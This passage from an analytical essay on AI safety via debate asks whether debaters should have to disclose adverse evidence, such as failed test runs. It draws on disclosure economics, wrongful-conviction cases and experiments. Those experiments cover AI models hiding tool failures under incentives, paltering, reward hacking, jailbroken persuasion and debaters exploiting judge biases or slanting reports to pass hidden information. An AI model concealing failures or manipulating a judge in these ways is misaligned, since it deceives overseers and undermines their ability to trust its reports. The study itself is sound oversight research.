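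The model assumes that the evidence is conclusive and that investigators never find an honest prosecutor guilty. Neither assumption holds for the software update, because debaters can dispute what four failures in 20 runs show, and a judge can wrongly suspect an honest debater.

### What happened when prosecutors opened their files

Open-file discovery lets the defence read the whole case file, so nobody has to predict what will turn out to be material. Texas adopted it through the Michael Morton Act, which the governor signed in May 2013 (Baer, 2016). Morton had spent 25 years in prison, convicted of killing his wife, while the prosecution held evidence implicating another man.

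Until 2004, North Carolina's discovery rules worked much like the narrower federal ones, according to NACDL. Turner and Redlich surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers there, under the later open-file rules, and in neighbouring Virginia, which let prosecutors withhold important documents such as witness statements. Disclosure was broader in North Carolina but, as Gould and colleagues point out, impeachment material and evidence held by investigating agencies were no more likely to reach the defence there than in Virginia. Those gaps are serious because many of the known violations involve impeachment evidence or evidence that never got to the prosecutor. The survey also measures what lawyers believe happens, so it misses evidence they never learned about. Turner and Redlich defend surveying lawyers as a standard method, and it is hard to see how else to study files that outsiders cannot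 read.

Even a complete file helps only if the defence reads it. *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases* examines records from the online platforms that prosecutors in four Texas counties used to share evidence in felony cases between 2018 and 2020, and finds that a substantial number of defence lawyers never opened any of it. The published version (Braun, 2025) mentions lack of time and resources as one possible reason.

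Gould and colleagues estimate that full disclosure alone would have prevented only five of the 22 wrongful convictions they studied. The estimate partly depends on judging how trials that never took place would have ended, although in one of the five cases a jury acquitted the defendant at a retrial after hearing the withheld evidence. Much of the other withheld evidence was a lead to another suspect, which somebody would still have had to investigate. Other problems, such as officials coaching or pressuring witnesses in eight of the cases, left nothing in the file to find. One defence lawyer asked for the witnesses' criminal records, heard nothing back and assumed there were none.

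Disclosure would probably do more good in the software example, because the four failures are finished results rather than leads, and an AI opponent can read 20 entries quickly. But it may also hurt honest parties. In another model, Daughety and Reinganum find that required disclosure makes convicting the innocent less likely overall, but that a more extensive requirement raises the risk for some innocent defendants.

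### Which of these failures an AI debater would share

Some of the causes are specific to human offices. Adam Gershowitz, as summarised by the Death Penalty Information Center, blames many accidental violations on poor training and very heavy caseloads. Prosecutors in Cook County, which includes Chicago, had 300 or more open cases at a time. The Los Angeles prosecutor's office has to collect evidence from nearly a hundred law enforcement agencies. An AI debater has no such backlog, and a simple program can save every test result as it comes in and copy all of a helper's results to one place. The designer would have to set this up rather than leave it to the debater.

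AI debate would have almost the same problem if debaters judged the importance of their own evidence. A debater might sincerely dismiss a failed run, as the police dismissed the report about the drug dealer. An AI model may not develop tunnel vision the way a detective does, but training that rewards it for winning could produce the same omissions.

Withheld evidence could be discovered even less often in AI debate than in criminal justice. A prisoner has years to keep looking for it, perhaps with help from family or a journalist. After an AI debate, the verdict becomes a training reward and the next debate begins, so nobody has as strong a reason to go back to the test log.

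Prosecutors also face weak penalties. A ProPublica analysis of New York City cases from 2001 to 2011, described in Jackson Free Press' *Who Polices Prosecutors Who Abuse Their Authority?*, found 30 cases of harmful misconduct, most serious enough for a court to throw out a conviction. Only one prosecutor faced serious discipline. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, the restraint on prosecutors is largely conscience. A debater that cares only about the verdict has a moral cost of zero. With the invented numbers above, the penalty would have to be 360, or 36 times the value of winning, to make disclosure the better choice for that debater.

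## Does an opponent already bring omitted evidence out?

A debater with no commitment to honesty may still disclose adverse evidence if withholding it would hurt its case more. Economists have found two ways this can happen. A sceptical judge can assume that missing evidence is unfavourable, and an opponent can present what the debater left out. If either worked reliably, AI debate would not need a disclosure duty.

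### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose that, in the software update example, the judge knows the debater ran exactly 20 tests and the debater may show all 20 results instead of five. The debater still cannot fake a result.

A debater whose 20 runs all passed will show them all. If a debater with 19 passes and one failure shows only the passes, the judge will infer that the missing run failed, because a debater with 20 passes would have shown all 20. A debater with two failures can show at most 18 passes, and the judge will infer that both missing runs failed, because a debater with fewer failures would have shown more passes. The same reasoning, called unraveling, applies to any number of failures, so the judge always learns the exact number, whether the debater shows its failures or omits them.

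Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version using a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the quantity he sells. He ends up revealing everything relevant to the purchase, provided the buyer responds sensibly to the salesman's reports. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

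The proof is short. Let θ be the product's quality, *x* the salesman's data and *r*(*x*) what he reports. Because the salesman could always disclose everything, he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would:

$$E[\theta \mid r(x)] \ge E[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x$$

But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. If he overestimated some products, he would have to underestimate others, which this inequality rules out. His estimate must therefore match the full data every time.

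This requires what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". In the software example, the judge must count every missing run as a failure. Suppose a milder judge counts each missing run as half a failure and calls the update safe if at most 10% of the 20 runs failed. A debater that hides four failures is then counted as having two, which is exactly 10%, and wins. Extreme skepticism also penalizes an honest debater whose run went missing because a disk failed.

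Milgrom points out that his model makes the strong assumption that the buyer can check both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." In the software example, the judge can check that statement only because it knows there were 20 runs.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable items, even though the buyer is as sceptical as before. The same selection happens under the original rule, which let the debater show five runs. If the tests produced scores, the judge could still learn something from the five best, because the other 15 could be no better than the worst score shown. But if the results are only "pass" or "fail", the judge learns nothing about the other 15 from seeing five passes, because each of the others could be either.

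### What an informed opponent adds

An opponent can make up for a judge who is not sceptical. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' motives. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated judge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

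AI debate has this advantage because it is zero-sum. An opponent with the test log has a strong incentive to show the four failures, even if the judge doesn't know there were 20 runs or suspect that any are missing.

A naive judge can still go wrong if space is limited. Suppose only one of the 20 runs failed, so the update is safe under the 10% rule. The debater shows five passes and the opponent shows the failure. A judge that counts only the results shown sees one failure in six, or 17%, and wrongly calls the update unsafe. The debater can reply that the other 19 runs passed. If the judge knows that the opponent has the whole log, it can believe this claim, because the opponent would have shown a second failure if there were one.

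The opponent also has to notice the evidence and use it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the honest debaters often failed to do this in the debates that the judge got wrong.

### Two sides that can run their own tests

Economists have also modelled parties who decide what evidence to gather. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) give the example of a criminal trial in which 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and the defence lawyer wants them all acquitted.

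Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If only the prosecutor can investigate, the best strategy is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge understands how the investigation works, puts each incriminated defendant's chance of guilt at exactly 50%, and convicts all 60. If only the defence can investigate, it gathers nothing and the judge acquits everyone. If both can investigate, then in the only equilibrium the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

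Competition helps in this model because each side can add to what the other reveals but cannot take anything away. When two parties have directly opposed interests, full revelation is usually the only equilibrium. With two or more parties, full revelation is always an equilibrium, but that alone proves little. It holds even when all the parties would prefer silence, because once one of them has told the judge everything, the others can't keep anything from the judge by withholding it.

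Gentzkow and Kamenica show that their results still hold if each side investigates in private and can conceal bad results afterwards, as long as it can make verifiable claims about which investigation it ran and what it found. But the results do depend on some demanding assumptions:

- Gathering evidence costs nothing, and each side can run any investigation it likes.
- Neither side has private information when it chooses what to investigate.
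- The judge can process everything at no cost, so neither side can bury the other's evidence under useless material.

They also assume that one side can make its evidence depend on the other's in any way it chooses. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) shows that this assumption is not essential. In its model the two sides run independent experiments, and opposed interests still usually lead to full revelation. Either side could reveal the truth by itself, so neither will accept an outcome that is worse for it than full revelation. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than full revelation either. A version of the result holds even if each side has only one kind of experiment, as long as it can repeat that experiment as often as it wants.

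An opponent that can rerun the software tests freely therefore doesn't need the debater's log. But Ravindran and Cui find that competition can fail to reveal the truth, and can even leave the judge with less information than before, if both sides have access to only a very limited set of experiments. An opponent with time for only two test runs on an update that fails one time in five has a 64% chance of seeing no failures.

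Opposing debaters may also both want to keep something secret. Gentzkow and Kamenica change their example to a terrorism trial that depends on whether the CIA got a confession through torture. Each lawyer still wants to win, but both also want to keep terrorist groups from learning about the CIA's methods. At one level of concern for secrecy, the trial can end with the judge still 25% unsure what happened. If the concern is strong enough, neither lawyer reveals anything. Two AI debaters could behave similarly if a disclosure would lower both their rewards, for example by showing that both had broken a rule.

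### When only one debater has the log

An opponent without the log can still point to the debater's silence and ask the judge to draw the worst conclusion. A judge could formalize this by placing the burden of proof on whichever debater is likely to have the log, so that this debater loses unless it produces a complete record.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. It finds that hearing the parties works better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because an arbitrator who hears them can use the burden of proof to draw out what they know.

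The advantage depends on the evidence being genuine. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models two equally informed parties who can misreport what they know at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Some misreporting then occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the judge still learns everything, but these require the judge to react implausibly to unexpected reports. Under these conditions, an arbitrator who investigates alone can do better than one who relies on the parties, as Shin had suspected. An AI debater that can edit its own log might therefore deceive a judge even when its opponent knows what happened.

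The burden of proof can be unfair to an honest debater even when its evidence is genuine, because a debater that ran only five tests may be unable to prove that it ran no others.

### When nobody knows how much evidence there is

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) reviews several models of this problem. In Dye's model (1985), the party may have no evidence, so a party with bad evidence can pretend to have none. In Shin's model (2003), the evidence consists of good and bad signals, and the party can show any selection of them. Unraveling fails in both because the party cannot prove that it has nothing more to show.

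A simple example based loosely on Dye's model shows how quickly the judge's suspicion weakens. Suppose half of all updates are faulty, and one decisive test reveals whether an update is faulty. The debater may or may not have run the test. If it did and the update passed, it shows the result. If the update failed, it stays silent, as it would if it had never run the test.

| Chance that the debater ran the test | Chance that silence hides a failure | Chance that the update is faulty, given silence |
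|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 91% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 53% |

When the judge is certain that the debater ran the test, the debater gains nothing by hiding a failure. When there is a 50% chance that the debater ran it, hiding a failure leaves the judge only 67% sure that the update is faulty, instead of 100%. An honest debater that never ran the test is also worse off. The judge should think this debater's update is 50% likely to be faulty, but thinks 67% because some silent debaters are hiding failures. The judge reasons correctly in every row, but can't tell whether a silent debater is hiding a failure or never ran the test.

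The problem is worse if the record could be of any length. Jiang describes new hedge funds, which trade privately for a while before they accept outside investors. Investors do not know when the private trading began, so a manager can cut off a bad start and show only the recent returns. Even a long record could be missing its earliest returns.

In Jiang's model, a manager sometimes leaves in early losses that they could have cut. A very short record looks suspicious because managers with terrible results would also choose one. Jiang also mentions Dziuda's (2011) model, in which some parties are always honest and the others include a little bad news to look honest. A judge therefore should not assume that a debater that admits one failure has disclosed the rest.

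### When the judge can only say yes or no

Unraveling also depends on the judge being able to reward a slightly better record. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies what happens when the judge has only a few possible responses. In one version of its example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer chooses an expensive bundle, which the buyer does if the expected quality is at least 0.75. With full disclosure, the buyer chooses the bundle 25% of the time. But the seller can reveal only whether the quality is above 0.5. Products above 0.5 have an average quality of 0.75, so the buyer then chooses the bundle 50% of the time.

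The seller of an excellent product could prove its quality but has no reason to, because the buyer is already buying the bundle. So sellers of the best products never distinguish them from mediocre ones, and unraveling does not start.

The same can happen with the software update, even if the judge knows there were 20 runs and has room to see them all. Suppose the judge thinks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures are equally likely, and an update counts as safe if it has at most two. Every debater shows only 16 passes. The judge calculates a 60% chance that the update is safe and rules in its favour. Debaters with three or four failures therefore win when they should lose, and a debater with no failures has no reason to show its other four passes.

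This outcome is not inevitable. If the judge assumed the worst about the four missing runs, every debater with a safe update would show more passes, and the judge would then be right to assume the worst about the rest. Shishkin and colleagues likewise find that full disclosure remains an equilibrium, alongside others in which the seller withholds a lot.

Adding a third response does not necessarily help. In another version of the example, the buyer can also buy the product without the extras, which earns the seller half as much as the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, some products with a quality of only about 0.3 are grouped with those above 0.69, and the buyer takes the bundle for all of them.

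In these examples, only one party is informed. An opponent with the same log would show the third failure, and Ravindran and Cui's result covers judges who choose between two verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict is therefore a problem mainly when one debater has evidence that the other lacks.

A designer could instead base the reward on the judge's confidence, as Bowman describes. The debater with a clean record would then gain by raising the judge's confidence from 60% to 100%, and unraveling could begin. But this may weaken the incentive to look for evidence. If the reward is exactly proportional to the judge's confidence, a debater that has not yet run a test expects the possible gains and losses from honestly reporting the result to cancel out. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that with such rewards any amount of revelation can be an equilibrium, including none. A yes-or-no verdict can give an opponent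 a better reason to investigate.

### When the judge is not sceptical enough

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, mention two other obstacles to unraveling: disclosing evidence may be costly, and the judge may be naive. Naivety is the more serious concern for AI debate, where disclosure takes little more than space in the transcript. Unraveling requires the judge to think about missing evidence and work out who would have left it out, in every debate. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do this.

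Training an AI judge to be sceptical would help with known gaps, but the table above suggests that no fixed amount of scepticism is right for unknown ones. A judge that treats silence as proof of failure will be right if every debater runs the decisive test, but far too harsh if only one in ten does.

### A judging rule that exposes the side with less evidence

In most of these models, the judge hears the evidence and forms an opinion. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) instead lets the judge announce a rule for picking the winner before the debate begins. In its example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to help or hurt productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists know every case and argue opposite sides, but the politician has time to check only a few examples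 from each. Both economists can find four good examples, so the politician learns nothing by just asking each for four.

The politician can get more information by adding an arbitrary requirement, such as preferring examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages. But an economist with 32 examples is more likely to have one that fits than an economist with 8.

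A more systematic version ranks all the possible examples at random and announces the ranking in advance. Suppose each economist submits one example, and the higher-ranked one wins. Each should submit their highest-ranked example, whatever the other does. The top example among the 40 is equally likely to be any of them, so the economist with the weaker case wins with probability

$$\frac{8}{32+8} = 20\%$$

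The politician picks the right side 80% of the time after checking two examples. If each economist submits four examples and the politician ranks every possible set of four, the weaker side wins only about 0.2% of the time, because it can form 70 sets from its 8 examples while the stronger side can form 35,960 from its 32.

The politician can do better still if each economist knows which examples the other could use. The politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of the possible sets for each side. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted, and coin tosses made in advance decide each possible contest between two highlighted sets. The stronger side will have about 160 highlighted sets, and the weaker side will usually have one or none. Because the stronger side knows which sets the weaker side could use, it can almost always choose a winning set. Heckett and Conitzer show that the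 politician can pick the right side more than 99.99% of the time.

These rules measure how much evidence each side could have shown, without requiring either side to disclose it all. They assume that the judge can commit to the rule in advance and check every example, and that the side with more examples should win. The last assumption fails for the software update. With 16 passes and 4 failures, a random ranking would favour "safe" 80% of the time, even though the 20% failure rate is twice the limit.

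A designer could correct for this by giving each failure nine places in the ranking and each pass one. The two sides would then be even at two failures and 18 passes, which is the 10% limit. With four failures and 16 passes, the debater arguing "unsafe" would hold 36 of the 52 places and win 69% of the time. But if the log is private, that debater has no failures to submit, and the debater arguing "safe" wins every time.

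An AI debater could also generate favorable evidence, which the economists cannot do. The number of past minimum-wage increases is fixed, but a debater could run an easy test a thousand times and collect a thousand genuine passes. The judge would therefore need to decide in advance which tests count.

### When a duty could add something

A disclosure duty can correct a verdict only when two conditions hold together:

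1. The opponent will not supply the adverse information. It may lack the evidence and be unable to get it in time, fail to notice it, have no room to present it, or gain nothing by raising it.
2. The debater can win by staying silent. The judge may not know how much evidence exists, may be too trusting, may be unable to take it all in, or may give a yes-or-no verdict that the debater would win anyway.

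The debater with a private log of 20 runs meets both conditions. It would not meet the first if its opponent had the log and enough space, or the second if the judge knew the number of runs, had room for all of them and counted every gap as a failure.

Even then, the duty will not help if a debater that cares only about winning can breach it undetected.

In some debates, a duty to report only the number of tests run might be enough. If the judge could verify that number, was sceptical, and had room for all the results, it could work out the rest through unraveling. The duty would also protect an honest debater that ran only five tests, because the debater could prove there were no others.

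## What have experiments with AI systems shown about omission?

No published experiment appears to have imposed a disclosure duty on AI debaters, so the evidence on how much one would help is indirect. Some of it comes from studies of AI systems that persuade people with mostly true statements, and most of the rest comes from debates in which both sides saw the same evidence.

### How much persuasion survives an instruction to be accurate?

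*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model, which the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

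The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a "jailbroken" version with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". An AI fact-checker scored the model's claims.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing for it | Change in belief when arguing against it |
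|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken GPT-4o | 26.5% | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 5.9% | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The instruction cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 but made little difference to arguments against the theories.

But this average includes the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model was told to argue for the theory but never really did. In these, it often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect that the standard version had without the instruction. By that ratio, weaker arguments account for roughly 4 points of the 7-point fall, and the model's changes of side account for the other 3.

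The 64% figure is more relevant to AI debate, because a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to change sides. But it is probably too high for false claims in general. The model may have given up on the theories with the least true evidence for them, which would leave the ones that are easier to defend in the comparison.

Some of the remaining persuasion may also have come from lies. The model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and 5.9% of them were false, or roughly 0.7 per conversation. But lies were evidently not essential, because belief still rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. It rose by 5.1 points in the third experiment and by 11.5 points in the second, where the model was free to lie.

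Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side so that they imply something false. The first two usually involve omission, but the third need not. The experiment did not separate these methods or record which facts the model could have mentioned but didn't, so it is unclear how much of the 64% came from omission.

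The fourth experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23.2 points, while Gemini 3 Pro made them 89% of the time and raised belief by 16.1 points. This comparison provides no evidence that more lying means more persuasion, though the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

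None of these conversations included an opponent. The closest thing was a follow-up conversation in which an AI model corrected the earlier false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left participants more sceptical than they had been at the start. That is encouraging for debate, where an opponent can make corrections immediately. But the model was correcting specific false claims, and it would have much less to correct in a misleading conversation made up of true ones. Participants may also not notice by themselves that they are being misled, since in the first experiment they rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

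### Can a model learn to persuade by being rewarded for it?

The models in these experiments misled people because someone told them to, whereas a debater would learn from its rewards. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also used rewards to train a small model. One AI model, the sender, tried to persuade another, the receiver, to support a claim. The sender's reward depended only on the receiver's final position on a seven-point scale.

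Over three rounds, the sender moved the receiver by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 after. It also became more persuasive with a different company's receiver that was not used in training, where its average gain rose from 1.34 points to as much as 1.67. This suggests that it learned more than how to persuade one particular receiver.

Larger models did better without any special training. DeepSeek-R1 moved the original receiver by 1.27 points over three rounds, but by only 0.23 with a single message. Several rounds of debate may therefore give a persuasive debater more opportunity to persuade, as well as giving its opponent more chances to reply.

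Cheng and You describe this as persuasion through the strategic release of information, without deception. But their reward does not rule out deception, because a lie that persuaded the receiver would be rewarded as much as a well-chosen fact. They measured disclosure indirectly, by checking how similar a model's messages were to one another. Larger models' messages became less similar as the conversation went on, which shows that the models varied their approach but not that they withheld information. The study is better evidence that training can make a model more persuasive than that the model will learn to omit evidence.

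### Do AI agents hide failures when they have a reason to?

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving nine leading AI models 1,532 tasks, each in two versions with the same facts. One version described a routine job, and the other added a reason to deceive, such as a reward, a threat or weak checking. Some tasks resembled the software update example, in that a tool might return an error and the model would have to report what had happened.

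OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 2% of the routine tool-use tasks and 37% of those that gave it a reason to deceive. Across all models and task types, adding a reason raised the deception rate by an average of 42 percentage points. On the tool-use tasks, incentives such as rewards and rankings had the largest effect on eight of the nine models. AI debate gives both debaters this kind of incentive.

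Giving a model more reasons to deceive sometimes made it deceive less. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 59% of tool-use tasks when it had one reason to and in 19% when it had four, while its outright refusals rose from 24% to 57%. Xu and colleagues think the extra reasons made the manipulation more obvious. If so, debate is a harder test of honesty, because wanting to win an argument looks ordinary.

These rates do not show how common omission is, because concealing a failure and inventing a success both count as deception. An AI judge decided which responses were deceptive, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100. The disagreements were mostly about implicit concealment. Xu and colleagues say the judge was more sensitive to subtle deception than the reviewers were. It might also have seen concealment where there was none.

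Tests of AI honesty pay much less attention to omission than to lying. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, related to deception. All 50 test whether models make things up, but only nine test for omission. Three touch on statements that are technically true but misleading, though none focuses mainly on them. Presenting only the favourable evidence could fall into either category, so at most 12 of the 50 benchmarks test for anything like a debater who shows five passes and hides four failures.

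Shi and colleagues explain that omission is difficult to test because the tester must list the facts that belonged in the answer, whereas checking for a lie only requires comparing the statement with the truth. They recommend making a second version of existing factual tests to check whether a model reports everything relevant. This would be easy in the software update case, because a tester who writes the log of 20 runs knows which failures a debater left out.

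### What has debate done for judges?

Early experiments suggested that the benefit of debate depends on who has which information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews these experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with a setup where only the debaters could read the text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters with a text the judges couldn't see could help weaker AI judges too. But the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

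In the successful experiments, both debaters had the evidence that the judge lacked, so the results can't show how much an opponent helps when it has never seen the test log.

More recent results are mixed even when neither debater has a private source. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used AI debaters to argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who instead heard a single AI adviser argue for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The judges who saw debates had more room to improve because they started about ten points lower, but they also finished about nine points higher. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

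In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on simpler methods only when the judge was already capable enough. The paper's later version adds that the critic, the model that challenges an answer, must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, was 90% when the critic was right and 56% when the critic was wrong for one pair of models, and 88% and 47% for another.

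Part of this gap may arise because critics make more mistakes on difficult questions. The gap also suggests that a judge may follow a mistaken critic. In the software example, an opponent without the log could attack the wrong part of the update or accept that it is safe, and the judge might agree.

Researchers have also used debate to train models. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but that the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) provided the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. These results suggest that if leaving out evidence reliably fools the judge, training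 could reinforce it, but that an informed opponent could make it less rewarding.

In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues tested whether debate helps AI judges tell sound AI safety research from subtly sabotaged research. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, they reported "little to no benefit" from debate over a judge working alone. A different method, in which many AI agents each looked for a specific kind of sabotage, did somewhat better, but the difference was small enough to be noise.

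This experiment tested noticing rather than disclosure, because the AI systems could inspect the code that contained the sabotage. It still suggests a limit on what a disclosure duty could do. If a judge can't spot a flaw in material it already has, giving it more may not help unless the debater or the opponent points out the flaw. This is another reason to require a debater to tell the judge about its failures as well as hand over the log.

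### What happens when both sides have the same evidence?

Even when both debaters have all the evidence, how they present it can affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about who committed the crime in four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story, and the rules forbade inventing facts.

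The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The four techniques were using technical jargon, using logical fallacies, making the argument longer, and repeating an early claim to anchor the reader's opinion. Among 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges to be confident about any one of them.

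An ordinary attempt at rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the other. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so the study does not show that debaters would learn them through training.

Each debater opened with facts chosen to favour its side. But the openings were the same in the original and rewritten versions, so the 8.6 points do not measure the effect of choosing those facts. The rules banned new evidence in the final rebuttals. This would be a bad rule in a debate about the software update, because an opponent who realised late that four failures were missing could not bring them up.

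Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed for each story, so each percentage comes from a different pair of stories, and the second pair may just have been harder.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side was using the rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things. These judges may have been more careful readers, so telling everyone to look at physical evidence might not produce the same improvement.

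The form of a required disclosure could therefore matter as much as its content. A debater who must reveal four failures could surround them with jargon and a long explanation of why they are unimportant. A plain statement in a fixed format, separate from the debater's arguments, would make this harder.

### Why a correct verdict is not enough

Most debate experiments measure only whether the judge reached the right answer. Holland and colleagues argue that a debater can win honestly and still control much of what the judge learns.

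Suppose the software update is safe. An honest debater could convince the judge of this with many different sets of true claims. It might choose claims that also make a competitor's software look unreliable, and avoid evidence that the update collects more personal data. The judge would reach the correct verdict and hear nothing false, but the debater would have shaped the judge's other beliefs for its own reasons.

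Holland and colleagues study a theoretical form of debate in which the debater's reports have to be accurate only within a certain tolerance. The debater can slant each report slightly without losing, but risks losing if it slants them too much. Holland and colleagues show that the debater can use these small slants to give the judge information about a subject outside the debate, and that the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

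They propose that the cross-examiner, the opponent who challenges the reports, look for a debater that keeps departing from human judgment over many rounds, besides checking individual reports. Such a debater would have less influence on the final argument. This makes the debate more work to verify, and it limits only the type of slanting they studied, so a debater might find another way to control what the judge learns.

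A duty to disclose adverse information would not solve this problem. If the judge has to decide only whether the update will crash, the debater could leave out that it collects personal data, because that fact does not hurt the debater's case. A designer who wanted the judge to know about it would have to ask about privacy as well, or require the debater to disclose important side effects. A duty to disclose everything the judge might care about would be much harder to define.

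This result is mathematical, not experimental, so it shows what a debater could do but not how often AI systems do it. It also concerns a debater that wants something besides winning. A debater that cares only about the verdict has no reason to slant a debate it would win anyway.

### What would a direct test look like?

Debate experiments often encourage debaters to be selective. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructs debaters to prioritise sources that strongly support their side and to answer the judge's questions in whatever way most helps their argument. Its judging criteria deduct points for unsupported claims and misrepresented evidence, but a debater could avoid both deductions while leaving out every source that hurts its case.

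An experimenter could test a disclosure duty by giving one debater a log of 20 test runs, including four failures, and giving its opponent nothing. The same debate could then take place under three sets of rules:

- The debater may show any five results.
- The debater must tell the judge about every failure.
- A program automatically gives the judge a list of the failures.

Because the experimenter wrote the log, they could count exactly how many failures the debater disclosed. Comparing the first two sets of rules would show whether telling a debater to disclose makes a difference. Comparing the first and third would show whether judges do better when they are certain to receive the evidence. If the program helped but the instruction did not, the problem would be that the debater didn't follow the instruction. If neither helped, the judge might not understand the evidence or give it enough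 weight.

The experiment should also include honest debaters, whose updates are safe and who have nothing to hide. Otherwise, a judge that became suspicious of everyone would look like an improvement. Some of the honest debaters should be ones that ran only five tests, to measure how often the judge wrongly suspects them.

Costello and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that an instruction would work at first. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims when they told it to be accurate, even though they also told it to persuade. But they did not train it to win, and a debater that kept losing because it disclosed its failures could learn to ignore the instruction. The experimenter would have to repeat the test throughout training, with new logs each time.

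## Would compulsory disclosure make verdicts better?

Even if debaters obey every disclosure rule, verdicts might not improve. A rule may target a kind of omission that debaters seldom make, or give the judge more material than they can read. It may also give debaters a reason not to look for evidence against their own side.

### What people learn from selected evidence

Farina and colleagues tested concealment and selection in a game played by 414 students. Each round uses an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow and holds balls lettered A to D. In a red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in a yellow urn these percentages are swapped. The sender sees the urn's colour and *N* balls from it, and may show the receiver up to *K* of them. The receiver then guesses how likely the urn is to be red. Senders earn more when the guess is high, and receivers earn more when it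 is accurate. Senders cannot fake a ball, and both players know *N* and *K*.

The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess measures how much the receiver learned. It would be 1 if every guess were perfect and 0 if the guesses were unrelated to the colour. The table below gives the results when senders could show three balls. The last column is for an ideal receiver, who knows how senders behave on average and draws the right conclusion from what they show.

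| Balls the sender saw (*N*) | Share of the three slots filled | Correlation for actual receivers | Correlation for an ideal receiver |
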